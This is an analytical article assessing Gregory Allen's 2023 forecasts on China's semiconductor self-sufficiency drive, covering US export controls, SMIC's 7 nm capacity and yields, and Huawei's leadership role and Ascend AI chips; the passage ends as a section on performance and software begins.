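# Gregory Allen's 2023 forecasts about China's chip self-sufficiency drive and Huawei's role in it

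## What Allen argued in 2023

China's drive for chip self-sufficiency is a state campaign to replace imported semiconductors, and the imported machines and software used to make them, with Chinese ones. It became a central dispute with the United States after 2018, when the US government began cutting Chinese firms off from American chip technology. In 2023 the American analyst Gregory C. Allen wrote two reports on how the Chinese government was responding. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* came out in May (the May report) and *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* in October (the October report). Both contain forecasts specific enough to check. They differ most on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. The claim that Huawei leads the national effort appears only in the October report.

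In 2023 Allen was a centre director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He had come from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he oversaw the department's AI strategy (CSIS, 2022). He now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research. The Economist placed two of his other reports "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy", according to his SEMICON Taiwan speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*. He favoured the export controls and wanted them tighter, which may have influenced his predictions of how well they would work.

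### Chips and the machines that make them

A factory makes chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. The yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The factory pays for the whole wafer, so a low yield makes each working chip more expensive. Engineers call a generation of chipmaking technology a node and name it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes. Legacy chips, made on 28 nm or older nodes, still run cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Many companies design chips but own no factory, so they pay a foundry to make them. TSMC in Taiwan is a foundry, and so is SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips.

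The machines inside the factory, called chipmaking tools, print circuit patterns (lithography), etch them, deposit thin layers of material, and inspect and measure the result. Lithography machines use either deep ultraviolet light (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and EUV can print finer patterns. China has bought DUV machines but has never been able to buy EUV machines, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them and the Dutch government will not let ASML ship them to China.

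Logic chips do the calculating, DRAM is short-term memory and NAND is long-term storage. An AI chip needs logic dies and, beside them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend.

### The October 7 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools to make advanced chips. The department's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives three thresholds for a Chinese factory:

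- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, if they use non-planar transistors (ones that stand up from the silicon surface, as nearly all do at those nodes);
- DRAM at 18 nm or below;
- NAND with 128 layers or more.

A supplier needs a licence to send American goods to any factory that crosses one of these thresholds. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial" if the factory is Chinese-owned, and case by case if a multinational owns it.

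Allen thought the rules broke with 25 years of American policy. Washington had tried to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones, but now it restricted the whole country. It had also let China advance as long as it stayed behind, by about two nodes according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which Allen published through CSIS the same month. The new rules aimed to push China's most advanced capabilities below the level they had already reached. Advanced factories depend on a steady supply of spare parts, repairs and advice from toolmakers, and the rules cut off all of that along with new machines. In the October report, Allen wrote that the intended end point was a "pre-14 nm manufacturing level". Earlier governments had raised the thresholds every few years, but he expected Washington to leave them unchanged so that China would fall further behind as other countries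 advanced.

In the press release, officials speak only of restricting what China can buy and make. "Degrade" is Allen's word for their intent, but refusing parts to production lines that were already running is hard to explain any other way.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023. Allen wrote in *China Is Striking Back in the Tech War With the U.S.* (TIME, 2023) that these two countries and the United States together supply roughly 90 percent of the equipment in the world's chip factories.

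### The ZTE thesis

Allen's main argument in the May report is that China began responding to the threat of such controls four and a half years before these were imposed. ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had breached US sanctions by selling Iran equipment with American chips in it. It pleaded guilty, paid a $1.2 billion fine in March 2017 and then broke the terms of the settlement. In April 2018 Washington barred it from buying US-designed chips. Many of these had no substitute because international telecoms standards specify American parts, and ZTE's production stopped. Within months the company, which had been profitable, was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at Xi Jinping's personal request.

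Allen argues that from then on, China's leaders saw chips as a matter of national security first and economics second, and expected worse to come. He says the October 7 controls changed their tactics more than their strategy. One senior US official told him that even before those controls, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven".

The standard objection to export controls is that they push the target country to build its own industry. Allen concludes that if Beijing had already decided to do that regardless of cost, the objection loses most of its force, and Washington only has to make sure the attempt fails.

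He offers three kinds of evidence. One is a series of articles in Science and Technology Daily, a government newspaper, on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China could get only from abroad. Seven of them concerned semiconductors. Allen relies on an analysis by Ben Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He dates the series to July 2018, but according to CSET it ran from April to July. The earlier start supports his case because the first articles then appeared in the same month as the ban. But he presents the series as government-commissioned research, and newspaper articles are rather weak evidence of that.

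Only one of the speeches Allen quotes names ZTE. In November 2018, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that the ZTE ban showed why China needed core technologies under its own control. Xi said the same month that foreign protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance", and state media cut the word "self-reliance" from their international editions. By September 2020, Xi was comparing the task to China's nuclear weapons programme.

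Last, Allen cites what firms and ministries did. Chinese companies stockpiled far more chips and tools than they needed at the time, which suppliers called "non-market demand". The state renewed its national chip fund in 2019 with $35 billion, up from $21 billion in 2014. In July 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Document No. 8, which offered chip companies tax exemptions of up to ten years and described importing foreign equipment as something firms must do "temporarily". Allen reads that word as a statement of policy that China will use foreign tools only until it can do without them.

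This is fairly good evidence that Beijing's position had hardened before October 2022, but weaker evidence that ZTE was the cause. The United States put Huawei under export controls in May 2019 and tightened them in May 2020, two months before Document No. 8, so the document cannot separate the effect of the Huawei controls from that of the ZTE case. Allen concedes that ZTE was not the only factor, and in the October report he calls the Huawei controls a landmark as well. Document No. 8 also continued earlier policy. It built on chip policies of 2000 and 2011, as Caixin's *China Steps Up Policy Support for Integrated Circuits and Software* (2020) noted, and the Made in China 2025 plan had already set targets for replacing imports in 2015.

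### Objectives and tactics

Allen argued that after the US export controls of October 7, 2022, China wanted to limit its exposure to foreign economic pressure, deter more of that pressure, make other countries depend on China, and gain the economic and military benefits of AI. China was very exposed because it imported more than $350 billion of chips in 2020, more than it spent on imported oil, and Allen thought it would probably face a full embargo if it invaded Taiwan. It could use legacy chips to make other countries depend on it, because it was investing in them more than anyone else and carmakers everywhere need them.

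He then describes five tactics.

- Evading the controls. Smugglers could move AI chips in small lots, but Chinese firms also had legal routes. They could rent computing power abroad through the cloud, or buy the versions of Nvidia's AI chips that the company had slowed down to fit the rules. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that using one of these cost less than 10 percent in performance.
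- Splitting the United States from its allies. With Japan and the Netherlands already committed, Allen thought the real audience for Chinese threats was South Korea, Germany and the European Union.
- Espionage and recruitment. Officials in Taiwan told CSIS that Chinese design firms would often pay engineers 500 percent more than they could earn at home.
- Pressing Chinese firms to buy Chinese. "Are the chips in your crane all made locally?" Xi asked executives of a machinery company. In Chinese cars, only 5 percent of them were.
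- Retaliation, which so far meant holding up mergers that involved American chip companies and opening a cybersecurity review of Micron, the US memory maker.

Most of this continued older practices at higher intensity. Allen thought the attempt to build supply and demand together, starting with legacy chips and the tools to make them, was new. In his July 2023 TIME article, he called the all-Chinese supply chain the most important part of the strategy.

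Allen turned to Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, for the logic behind it. Lu had sat on the expert committee for China's passenger jet, according to Sinification's *US-China Chip War*, a newsletter that translated an interview with him in early 2023. Under Lu's plan, Chinese factories would first replace the American tools on their production lines with Chinese, Japanese, Korean and European ones, and then replace everything foreign. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, he proposes starting at 28 nm, where he thinks an all-Chinese line is achievable, and moving to 14 nm once that works. He wants a special body under the Communist Party's Central Committee to run the project, modeled on the one that oversaw China's atomic bomb. He does not insist that production become 100 percent domestic. He says that "depends on the specific situation", as long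 as no foreign government can choke off production.

Allen says only that China seemed to be "exploring" this approach. He is right to be cautious, because Lu was complaining that Beijing had not adopted it. Lu wrote that the State Council had issued a chip policy every few years since 2000, and none had made an independent industrial base its goal. That is in tension with Allen's use of Document No. 8. Perhaps both are right, and by 2020 Beijing wanted independence but was still funding technologies one at a time.

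### What each report says about Huawei

The May report has little on Huawei. Allen lists the company among the targets of earlier US sanctions and cites two of its statements as signs that some influential firms shared the government's goal. In March 2023, Huawei's chairman promised to "render our support" to the Chinese chip industry's efforts at self-reliance. Huawei also said that it had worked with Chinese partners to develop software for designing chips at 14 nm and above, which it expected to verify within the year. Allen does not say that Huawei was in charge of anything, and his TIME article two months later mentions the company only as a target of sanctions.

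On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7 nm chip that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made. Allen wrote the October report in response. He says that in March the Chinese government had reportedly put four companies at the center of a new self-reliance initiative: Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura. He writes that Huawei was "effectively the leader" of this team and had a privileged position to influence chip policy. He lists ten kinds of project that Huawei and its partners had under way, from design software, tools and factories to AI models, operating systems and cloud computing, and describes them together as an attempt to build a computing ecosystem independent of the United States. He had grown more careful about the 14 nm software. No outsider had verified it, and his industry sources thought Huawei had most likely designed the phone's chip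 with pirated American programs.

The Financial Times broke the news of the initiative two months before the May report. Tech Monitor's summary of the story names five firms, the fifth being the foundry Hua Hong. The firms were to get more say over state research, and subsidies without the usual performance targets. China Economic Review's *China increases some chipmaker powers* lists the same five. Neither summary ranks Huawei above the others, so calling it the leader rather than a member looks like Allen's own judgment, which needs checking separately from the initiative itself.

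### The claims to check

Some of what people might call Allen's forecasts are really other people's, which he passed on with more or less endorsement. In his own voice he asserts that:

- the October 7 controls had set SMIC and other leading Chinese firms back by years;
- China would need a complete domestic supply chain before it could make chips past the October 7 thresholds;
- more subsidy would do little good, and would probably enrich corrupt officials sooner than it produced leading firms;
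- the United States and its allies could replace Chinese rare earths far more easily than China could replace their chipmaking tools;
- Huawei was effectively the leader of the national effort (October);
- Nvidia's slowed-down chips would remain more attractive than Huawei's for at least the next few years (October).

Executives, officials and unnamed industry sources supplied these judgments:

- Chinese toolmakers would probably supply most new equipment for factories at 90 nm and above, but were unlikely to reach even 5 percent of the market at 28 nm within three years, meaning by the spring of 2026;
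- Chinese chip subsidies had already passed what the industry could productively absorb;
- no combination of Chinese toolmakers could produce even 10 percent of the types of advanced tools that a 7 nm factory needs (October);
- SMIC's yield at 7 nm was roughly 50 percent, and its two most advanced Shanghai factories would together reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 (October).

And he left these open:

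- China might extend its retaliation to rare earths, though it seemed to have calculated that this would do more harm than good;
- a dominant position in legacy chips could give China real coercive power over industries such as carmaking;
- the drive might prove a strategic error that leaves Beijing subsidising uncompetitive chips for ever, as happened in the Soviet Union, or it might produce companies that can pay their own way, as it did in cars and solar cells (October).

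## SMIC's production of 7 nm chips

In the May report, Allen wrote that the "entire Chinese semiconductor ecosystem has to be domestically self-sufficient" before China could make chips past the October 7 thresholds. He compared a set of chipmaking tools to a jet airliner, which cannot fly without wings, engines, electronics and landing gear. A first-rate Chinese etching machine would be nearly useless by itself. Before the controls, China could improve its etching tools while it lagged in lithography and bought the rest abroad. Allen argued that it would now have to overcome every barrier before it could start making the restricted chips.

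Taken literally, this was already false when Allen published it. SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips, which fall under the controls, since 2019. It was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest and perhaps a year earlier, as Allen wrote in the October report. Those first 7 nm chips were for mining cryptocurrency. They lack dense on-chip memory, which makes them easier to produce than a phone processor, so in May 2023 it was still possible to treat them as a curiosity. That became much harder in August, when Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, whose processor has a 5G modem on the same die. Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chips that year. China's toolmakers were far from self-sufficient, and Allen had no doubt that SMIC was using American machines.

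In May, Allen listed SMIC among the firms that the controls had "set back years", but in October he partly retracted this, writing that its peak capability had advanced. The memory maker YMTC was a better example, since the controls had forced it to abandon a 232-layer NAND chip, at least for a time.

On a more charitable reading, Allen meant production that could last and grow without foreign tools. His argument supports this reading better than his wording does. A factory needs a complete set of machines, but SMIC already owned a set. The controls could shut the factory down only if the machines wore out and nobody supplied parts, and they could stop SMIC from adding a second set only if nobody sold it the machines. So the test of this claim is how fast SMIC's 7 nm capacity has grown and whose machines SMIC used to expand it.

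### Why the controls did not stop SMIC

Allen writes in the October report that nearly all the tools that make 14 nm chips can also make 7 nm chips. Industry sources told CSIS that the overlap sometimes exceeds 90 percent. When SMIC bought equipment for 14 nm production, it therefore also acquired most of what it needed for 7 nm.

In December 2020 the US government put SMIC on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, but told officials to presume denial of export licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any machine is unique to those nodes, and officials often approved applications that pointed this out. Allen cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, that officials granted to SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. The rule also covered only goods of US origin, so it left out many tools that American companies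 built in Singapore and Malaysia. It definitely blocked almost nothing except EUV lithography, which the Dutch were already withholding. According to Allen's sources, officials began refusing nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories only after August 2021.

By October 2022 SMIC had a large stock of machines and possibly of spare parts, and it could keep buying from other countries for most of the next year. Japan's controls took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, though Dutch firms could deliver under existing licences until 1 January 2024. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen quotes. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. South Korean firms sold parts and trained staff.

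Analysts and Allen's sources disagreed about whether SMIC had also broken the law to get tools. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, accused it of buying machines "for 28 nm" and using them for 7 nm. One of Allen's sources called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said the rumours of whole machines being diverted were entirely false. Allen reached no conclusion and called for an investigation.

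Some of these gaps were temporary, but the overlap in equipment between nodes is permanent and still limits what the controls can do. ASML's older NXT:1980 scanners can make 7 nm-class chips, as *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) pointed out. ASML could still sell the scanners to China, even to certain SMIC sites.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

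A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In one exposure, they can print parallel lines with a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about 80 nm. The finest features of a 7 nm chip need a pitch of 30 to 40 nm. EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print many of these patterns in a single exposure, but a factory using DUV has to build them up in stages.

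One method is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between. This halves the pitch, but the second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of where it should. For the tightest layers, engineers use a method that aligns itself:

1. Print lines at a wide pitch and etch them into a temporary layer.
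2. Deposit a thin film over everything, so that it coats both sides of each line.
3. Etch the film off the flat surfaces and remove the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was.
4. Use these walls as the new lines and repeat steps 2 and 3. There are now four walls for every line on the mask.
5. Cut the walls with further masks wherever the circuit needs a gap, and etch the result into the wafer.

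SMIC's newest process, N+3, uses this technique to turn a mask pattern with a 128 nm pitch into silicon fins 32 nm apart, according to *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about a SemiAnalysis teardown. The fins are the upright ridges that form the transistors.

Every extra round adds chances for a defect and takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and each one costs more. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that small errors in film thickness and alignment leave edges in the wrong place, and that these errors get worse the further engineers push the method. Under an electron microscope, the trenches for N+3's finest wiring have visibly sloping walls.

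TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, and its early production had reached a 76 percent yield in 2017. It then adopted EUV because that was faster and more reliable, but SMIC cannot do the same.

### How many wafers

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ partly because some cover 14 nm and 7 nm together and others cover 7 nm alone. In October 2023 one of Allen's sources put SMIC's capacity at 35,000 wafers a month for the two nodes combined, about a third of it at 7 nm. Besides the forecast of 50,000 for both nodes, Allen wrote in his conclusion that SMIC would "likely soon achieve" 35,000 a month at 7 nm alone.

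Allen returned to the subject in March 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Patel and colleagues published their estimate in September 2025. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gave a much lower figure for the whole country.

| Source | Date it refers to | What it counts | Wafers a month |
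|---|---|---|---|
| October report | October 2023 | SMIC capacity, 14 nm and 7 nm | 35,000 |
| October report | end of 2024 (forecast) | SMIC capacity, 14 nm and 7 nm | 50,000 |
| March 2025 report | around the end of 2024 | SMIC production, 7 nm only | 20,000 |
| March 2025 report | end of 2025 (target) | SMIC production, 7 nm only | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | end of 2025 (forecast) | SMIC capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 |
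| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | under 20,000 (month implied) |

Allen's figure of 35,000 wafers at 7 nm was too high, at least for the following year. His forecast of 50,000 is harder to judge, because nobody gives a combined figure for 7 nm and 14 nm capacity at the end of 2024. If 14 nm capacity had stayed at the 23,000 or so that his October numbers imply, the total would have been about 43,000, not far below his forecast.

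A shortage of American tools held SMIC back. In December 2024 it had enough DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below, according to the sources for the March 2025 report, but it lacked American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Making chips without EUV probably made the shortage worse, since every extra round of patterning needs more etching and deposition.

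SMIC found the tools it lacked inside China. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had bought American machines that Washington restricted only for certain users and uses. SiEn and Pensun had told the sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and denied any link to Huawei. The two companies had too few customers to use all the machines they bought. According to Allen's sources, SMIC negotiated for the machines in late 2024, and by early 2025 they were installed or awaiting installation at its most advanced Shanghai factory. Moving them there without a new export licence was illegal under US law.

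The target of 50,000 wafers a month depended on these machines and on having enough factory space. SMIC had planned for at most 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced Shanghai factories, split about evenly, so making 50,000 at 7 nm would require either using space in the 14 nm factory or placing equipment closer together.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to come close to the target, and called their figure of 45,000 conservative. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's figure for the end of 2025 is less than half of theirs, although it covers every Chinese producer. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, since new machines take months to tune and a line can have its tools in place long before it runs at full rate. One of Nikkei's sources said the bottleneck was still "the quality and quantity of the output". But if this explained the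 whole gap, more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity would have been idle during a severe shortage, and it is hard to believe that would last long. Either the forecast was too high or Nikkei's two sources were counting something narrower, and the published evidence does not settle which.

The shortage of 7 nm capacity at SMIC is well documented. In July 2026, fifteen chip designers were competing for it, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years, and one of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. SMIC is copying its Shanghai methods at its Beijing plants. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has joined the effort, and Huxiu reports that it is licensing both N+2, the process used for the Mate60 Pro chip, and N+3.

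All this is consistent with the charitable version of Allen's May claim but does little to confirm it. SMIC increased its 7 nm production from roughly 12,000 wafers a month in October 2023 to 20,000 about a year later, and planned its next big expansion around second-hand American machines. Because SMIC has kept finding foreign tools, it has not yet had to show whether it could expand without them.

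### Yield and die size

A wafer count says little about how many working chips come out. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. The simplest model is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area. The right-hand side is the probability that a die of area A has no defects at all.

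According to the March 2025 report, the logic die of Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 665.61 mm² (about 6.66 cm²), and roughly 80 fit on a wafer. One source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 worked fully, a yield of 20 percent. Solving 0.20 = exp(−6.66 × D) gives a defect density, D, of about 0.24 defects per cm².

If the die shrinks to 400 mm² and the defect rate stays the same, the yield rises to exp(−4 × 0.24), or about 38 percent. Around 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, so about 54 work, compared with 16 at the larger size. Because a smaller die does less, the total area of working silicon is a fairer comparison, and it roughly doubles. At $10,000 per wafer, which Allen assumed in October 2023 based on TSMC's 7 nm prices, each good die costs about $185 instead of $625.

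Huawei seems to have followed this reasoning when it shrank the logic dies in its 2026 AI chips from about 665 to about 400 mm². The research group Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Many of the larger dies had come from TSMC, and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

The model is only approximate. Allen's October figure of 550 phone chips per wafer implies a die of about 115 mm². At the same defect rate, the model predicts a 76 percent yield for a die that size, but his sources in 2025 put the yield of SMIC's phone chips at 50 to 70 percent. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than the model predicts, and fewer small ones. The true yield for a 400 mm² die may be closer to a third.

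The 20 percent figure is disputed. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 percent. Allen's sources told him the 40 percent figure was wrong. He suggested that the newspaper's sources had counted chips that worked at reduced performance, which few of Huawei's customers wanted. If 40 percent was right, the defect rate would be about 0.14 per cm² and the yield for a 400 mm² die would be about 58 percent. For comparison, Nvidia's defect-free yield was about 41.5 percent when it moved its large chips to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020.

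Allen's estimate of roughly 50 percent in the October report has proved reasonably accurate if it referred to phone chips. He did not specify the type of chip, but the passage is about the Mate60 Pro phone.

### N+3 and the 5 nm forecast

In October 2023 Allen thought SMIC could probably make 5 nm chips without EUV, but with "poor unit economics", and he saw no clear path to more advanced chips. No major chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV. SMIC's closest attempt so far is N+3, which it uses to make the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Some people in the industry describe SMIC's newest technology as "five-nanometer-like".

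Two firms that took the chip apart disagree with that label. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis, which started with the same chip when it opened a teardown laboratory in June 2026, calls N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). N+3's finest wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest process, 18A, but SemiAnalysis considers that comparison cherry-picked. Intel chose looser wiring because 18A supplies power from the back of the chip. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reported that N+3 is 38 percent behind 18A on transistor density.

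SMIC's N+3 process has a density of 113.4 million transistors per mm², slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. TSMC's 5 nm process has about 138 million. SMIC reached this density partly through tighter wiring and partly through layout changes, such as placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of a transistor. This required more manufacturing steps and increased energy use. According to Huxiu, the main processor core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and does integer arithmetic 20 percent faster.

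SMIC has not reached 5 nm by density, so Allen's forecast about the cost of doing this has not been tested directly. The evidence on N+3 suggests he is right. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights told 3DTested that he expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) went further and judged N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. Yet Nikkei and Epoch AI both report that Huawei is using N+3 for these chips, which smaller dies help explain. TechInsights may also be applying a commercial standard that Huawei does not have to meet. No yield or wafer price for N+3 has been published, so "uneconomic" remains an inference from how SMIC makes the chips.

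Allen recognized in 2023 that poor economics might not stop production. At his assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, $4.2 billion a year would pay for the entire output of a factory making 35,000 7 nm wafers a month, and he named subsidies or a protected home market as ways to sustain it. The controls have since helped protect that market, because Chinese AI chip designers can no longer count on TSMC. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its profit nearly tripled to $479 million. Those results include legacy chips, so they do not show that 7 nm production is profitable.

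SMIC's next process, N+4, could in theory match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but more of its layers would need fourfold patterning. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for an AI chip due in late 2028, about eight years after TSMC began mass production at 5 nm.

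## Huawei's leading role and its AI chips

In the October report, Allen calls Huawei the leader largely because of how much of the computing industry it was trying to cover. He lists ten kinds of project, from chip factories to cloud computing, including the software that programmers need to use AI chips. This breadth makes Huawei a partner or customer of many Chinese firms, but it does not mean that Huawei directs them.

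Better evidence came on 17 February 2025, when Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping at a meeting with technology executives that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies. According to the March 2025 report, he said the network would make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the whole chip value chain by 2028. Ren had an interest in making Huawei sound indispensable, and the 70 percent could be a share of spending, of chips or of types of tool. Still, he seems unlikely to have invented the claim in front of Xi and other executives.

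Huawei appears to have used this network in early 2025 to transfer American machines to SMIC. Allen's sources credited Huawei with arranging the transfer, and one of the three factories that gave up machines was Huawei's own. It is unclear how many other factories Huawei controls. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby group, had warned that Huawei had bought at least two chip plants and was building three more under other companies' names, with about $30 billion of state money. The other two sellers, SiEn and Pensun, denied any link to Huawei. If that is true, Huawei got independent companies to give up scarce equipment, which would be good evidence that it leads the industry. If it is false, Huawei was only moving machines among its own affiliates.

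Huawei's influence over SMIC matters most, because in early 2025 SMIC had the only working 7 nm production line in China. Allen's industry sources said that Huawei's size as a customer and its standing with the government gave it more leverage over SMIC than any other AI chip designer had. He concluded that Huawei could limit how much capacity its Chinese competitors got, and would therefore be the most important AI chip company in China even if its designs were not the best.

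Other firms have good reason to resist this. SMIC has so little 7 nm capacity that every wafer it reserves for Huawei is unavailable to another customer. Alibaba and Tencent also compete with Huawei in cloud computing. The Information reported in 2025 that this rivalry was one reason the big Chinese internet companies had been slow to order Huawei's AI chips.

The government has also backed companies other than Huawei. In December 2025 two rival AI chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and the Financial Times reported that Beijing had put AI chips from Cambricon on an official procurement list along with Huawei's. Some of the national effort began without Huawei. From 2019 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain.

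ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites estimates by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. For 2026, Bernstein predicted about 8 percent for Nvidia and 50 percent for Huawei. On these figures, Huawei would gain only 10 of the 32 percentage points Nvidia loses, while other suppliers would gain the remaining 22, roughly doubling their combined share.

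"Effectively the leader" is a fair description of Huawei's position in AI chips and advanced logic. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) similarly describes Huawei as "spearheading" the self-sufficiency drive and leading a state-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. But "effectively the leader" is too strong for the chip industry as a whole. The evidence points to influence rather than formal authority, and there is little of it for memory and legacy chips, where other companies do most of the manufacturing.

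### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei has sold Ascend chips since 2019. TSMC manufactured them until May 2020, when new US rules cut Huawei off. Communist Party leaders had recently ordered government agencies to stop using foreign technology within three years. This should have been a great opportunity for Huawei, but it could not supply enough chips, and Allen notes that Nvidia got the business instead.

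Huawei later regained access to TSMC through shell companies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, puts two of these dies in one package, so 2 million are enough for 1 million chips. About a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging, the step that joins the logic dies to their memory, leaving around 750,000 working chips.

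SMIC would have struggled to make that many, because at 16 good dies per wafer it would have needed 125,000 wafers, more than six months of its entire 7 nm production at the rate of late 2024. Huawei's early AI chip sales are therefore poor evidence of self-sufficiency. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to block Huawei's access to TSMC with a rule that in effect lets TSMC make advanced AI chips only for approved designers. Allen thought the rule would probably work, though he warned that an approved company might be tempted to act as a front for Huawei.

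The memory in Huawei's AI chips was also foreign. The US plan to stop all sales of advanced HBM to China leaked in August 2024 but took effect only in December, so Huawei had about four months to buy as much as it could. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of production.

### How many chips SMIC could make

In the March 2025 report, Allen worked out what would happen if SMIC reached its target of 50,000 7 nm wafers a month and used them all for Ascend chips:

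50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% yield = 800,000 good dies a month

That is enough for 400,000 910Cs a month, or about 300,000 after packaging losses. The annual totals are 9.6 million dies and 3.6 million finished chips. Allen meant this as a ceiling. He thought SMIC was unlikely to give all its 7 nm capacity to Ascend, because Huawei also needs chips for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

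His earlier figure, in the October report, was "perhaps 10 million" AI chips a year even at low yields. This was also hypothetical, and assumed a factory that made 35,000 wafers a month and no phone chips. It implies a yield of about 30 percent if the dies were as large as the 910B's. It also assumes one die per chip. The 910C uses two, so the same output would make 5 million 910Cs before any packaging losses.

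Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including some already in stock. That is about a sixth of either figure.

Phones account for much of the difference. Allen cited analysts in touch with Huawei's suppliers who expected 60 million Huawei phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC chips. That many phones would take 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, at 550 dies per wafer and a yield of 50 to 70 percent. SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month at the end of that year.

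The number of wafers left for AI chips in 2026 depends on whose estimate of SMIC's capacity is right. If phones still take the same number of wafers and SMIC makes 20,000 a month, slightly above Nikkei's figure for all of China, at most 7,000 a month are left. That is enough for about 1.3 million dies of the old size in a year, which is close to Huawei's plan. If SMIC can make 45,000 a month, as Patel and colleagues forecast, the remaining wafers are enough for more than 5 million dies, and something other than wafer supply must be limiting Huawei's output.

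High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the obvious candidate for the bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production. The stockpile that Allen's sources described would have run low around early 2026 unless Huawei found more. Memory was not among the ten projects that Allen listed in 2023, but Huawei's current generation of AI chips, the Ascend 950, is the first to use memory that the company designed itself. Huawei has disclosed little about how that memory is made. According to The Straits Times, Huawei recently raised the price of one version, the 950DT, by 60 percent and told customers that components were in short supply. This does not show whether the shortage is of memory or of logic dies.

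### Performance and software

AI chips are mainly used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it for users. Training is harder to move to new hardware because it can require thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks.

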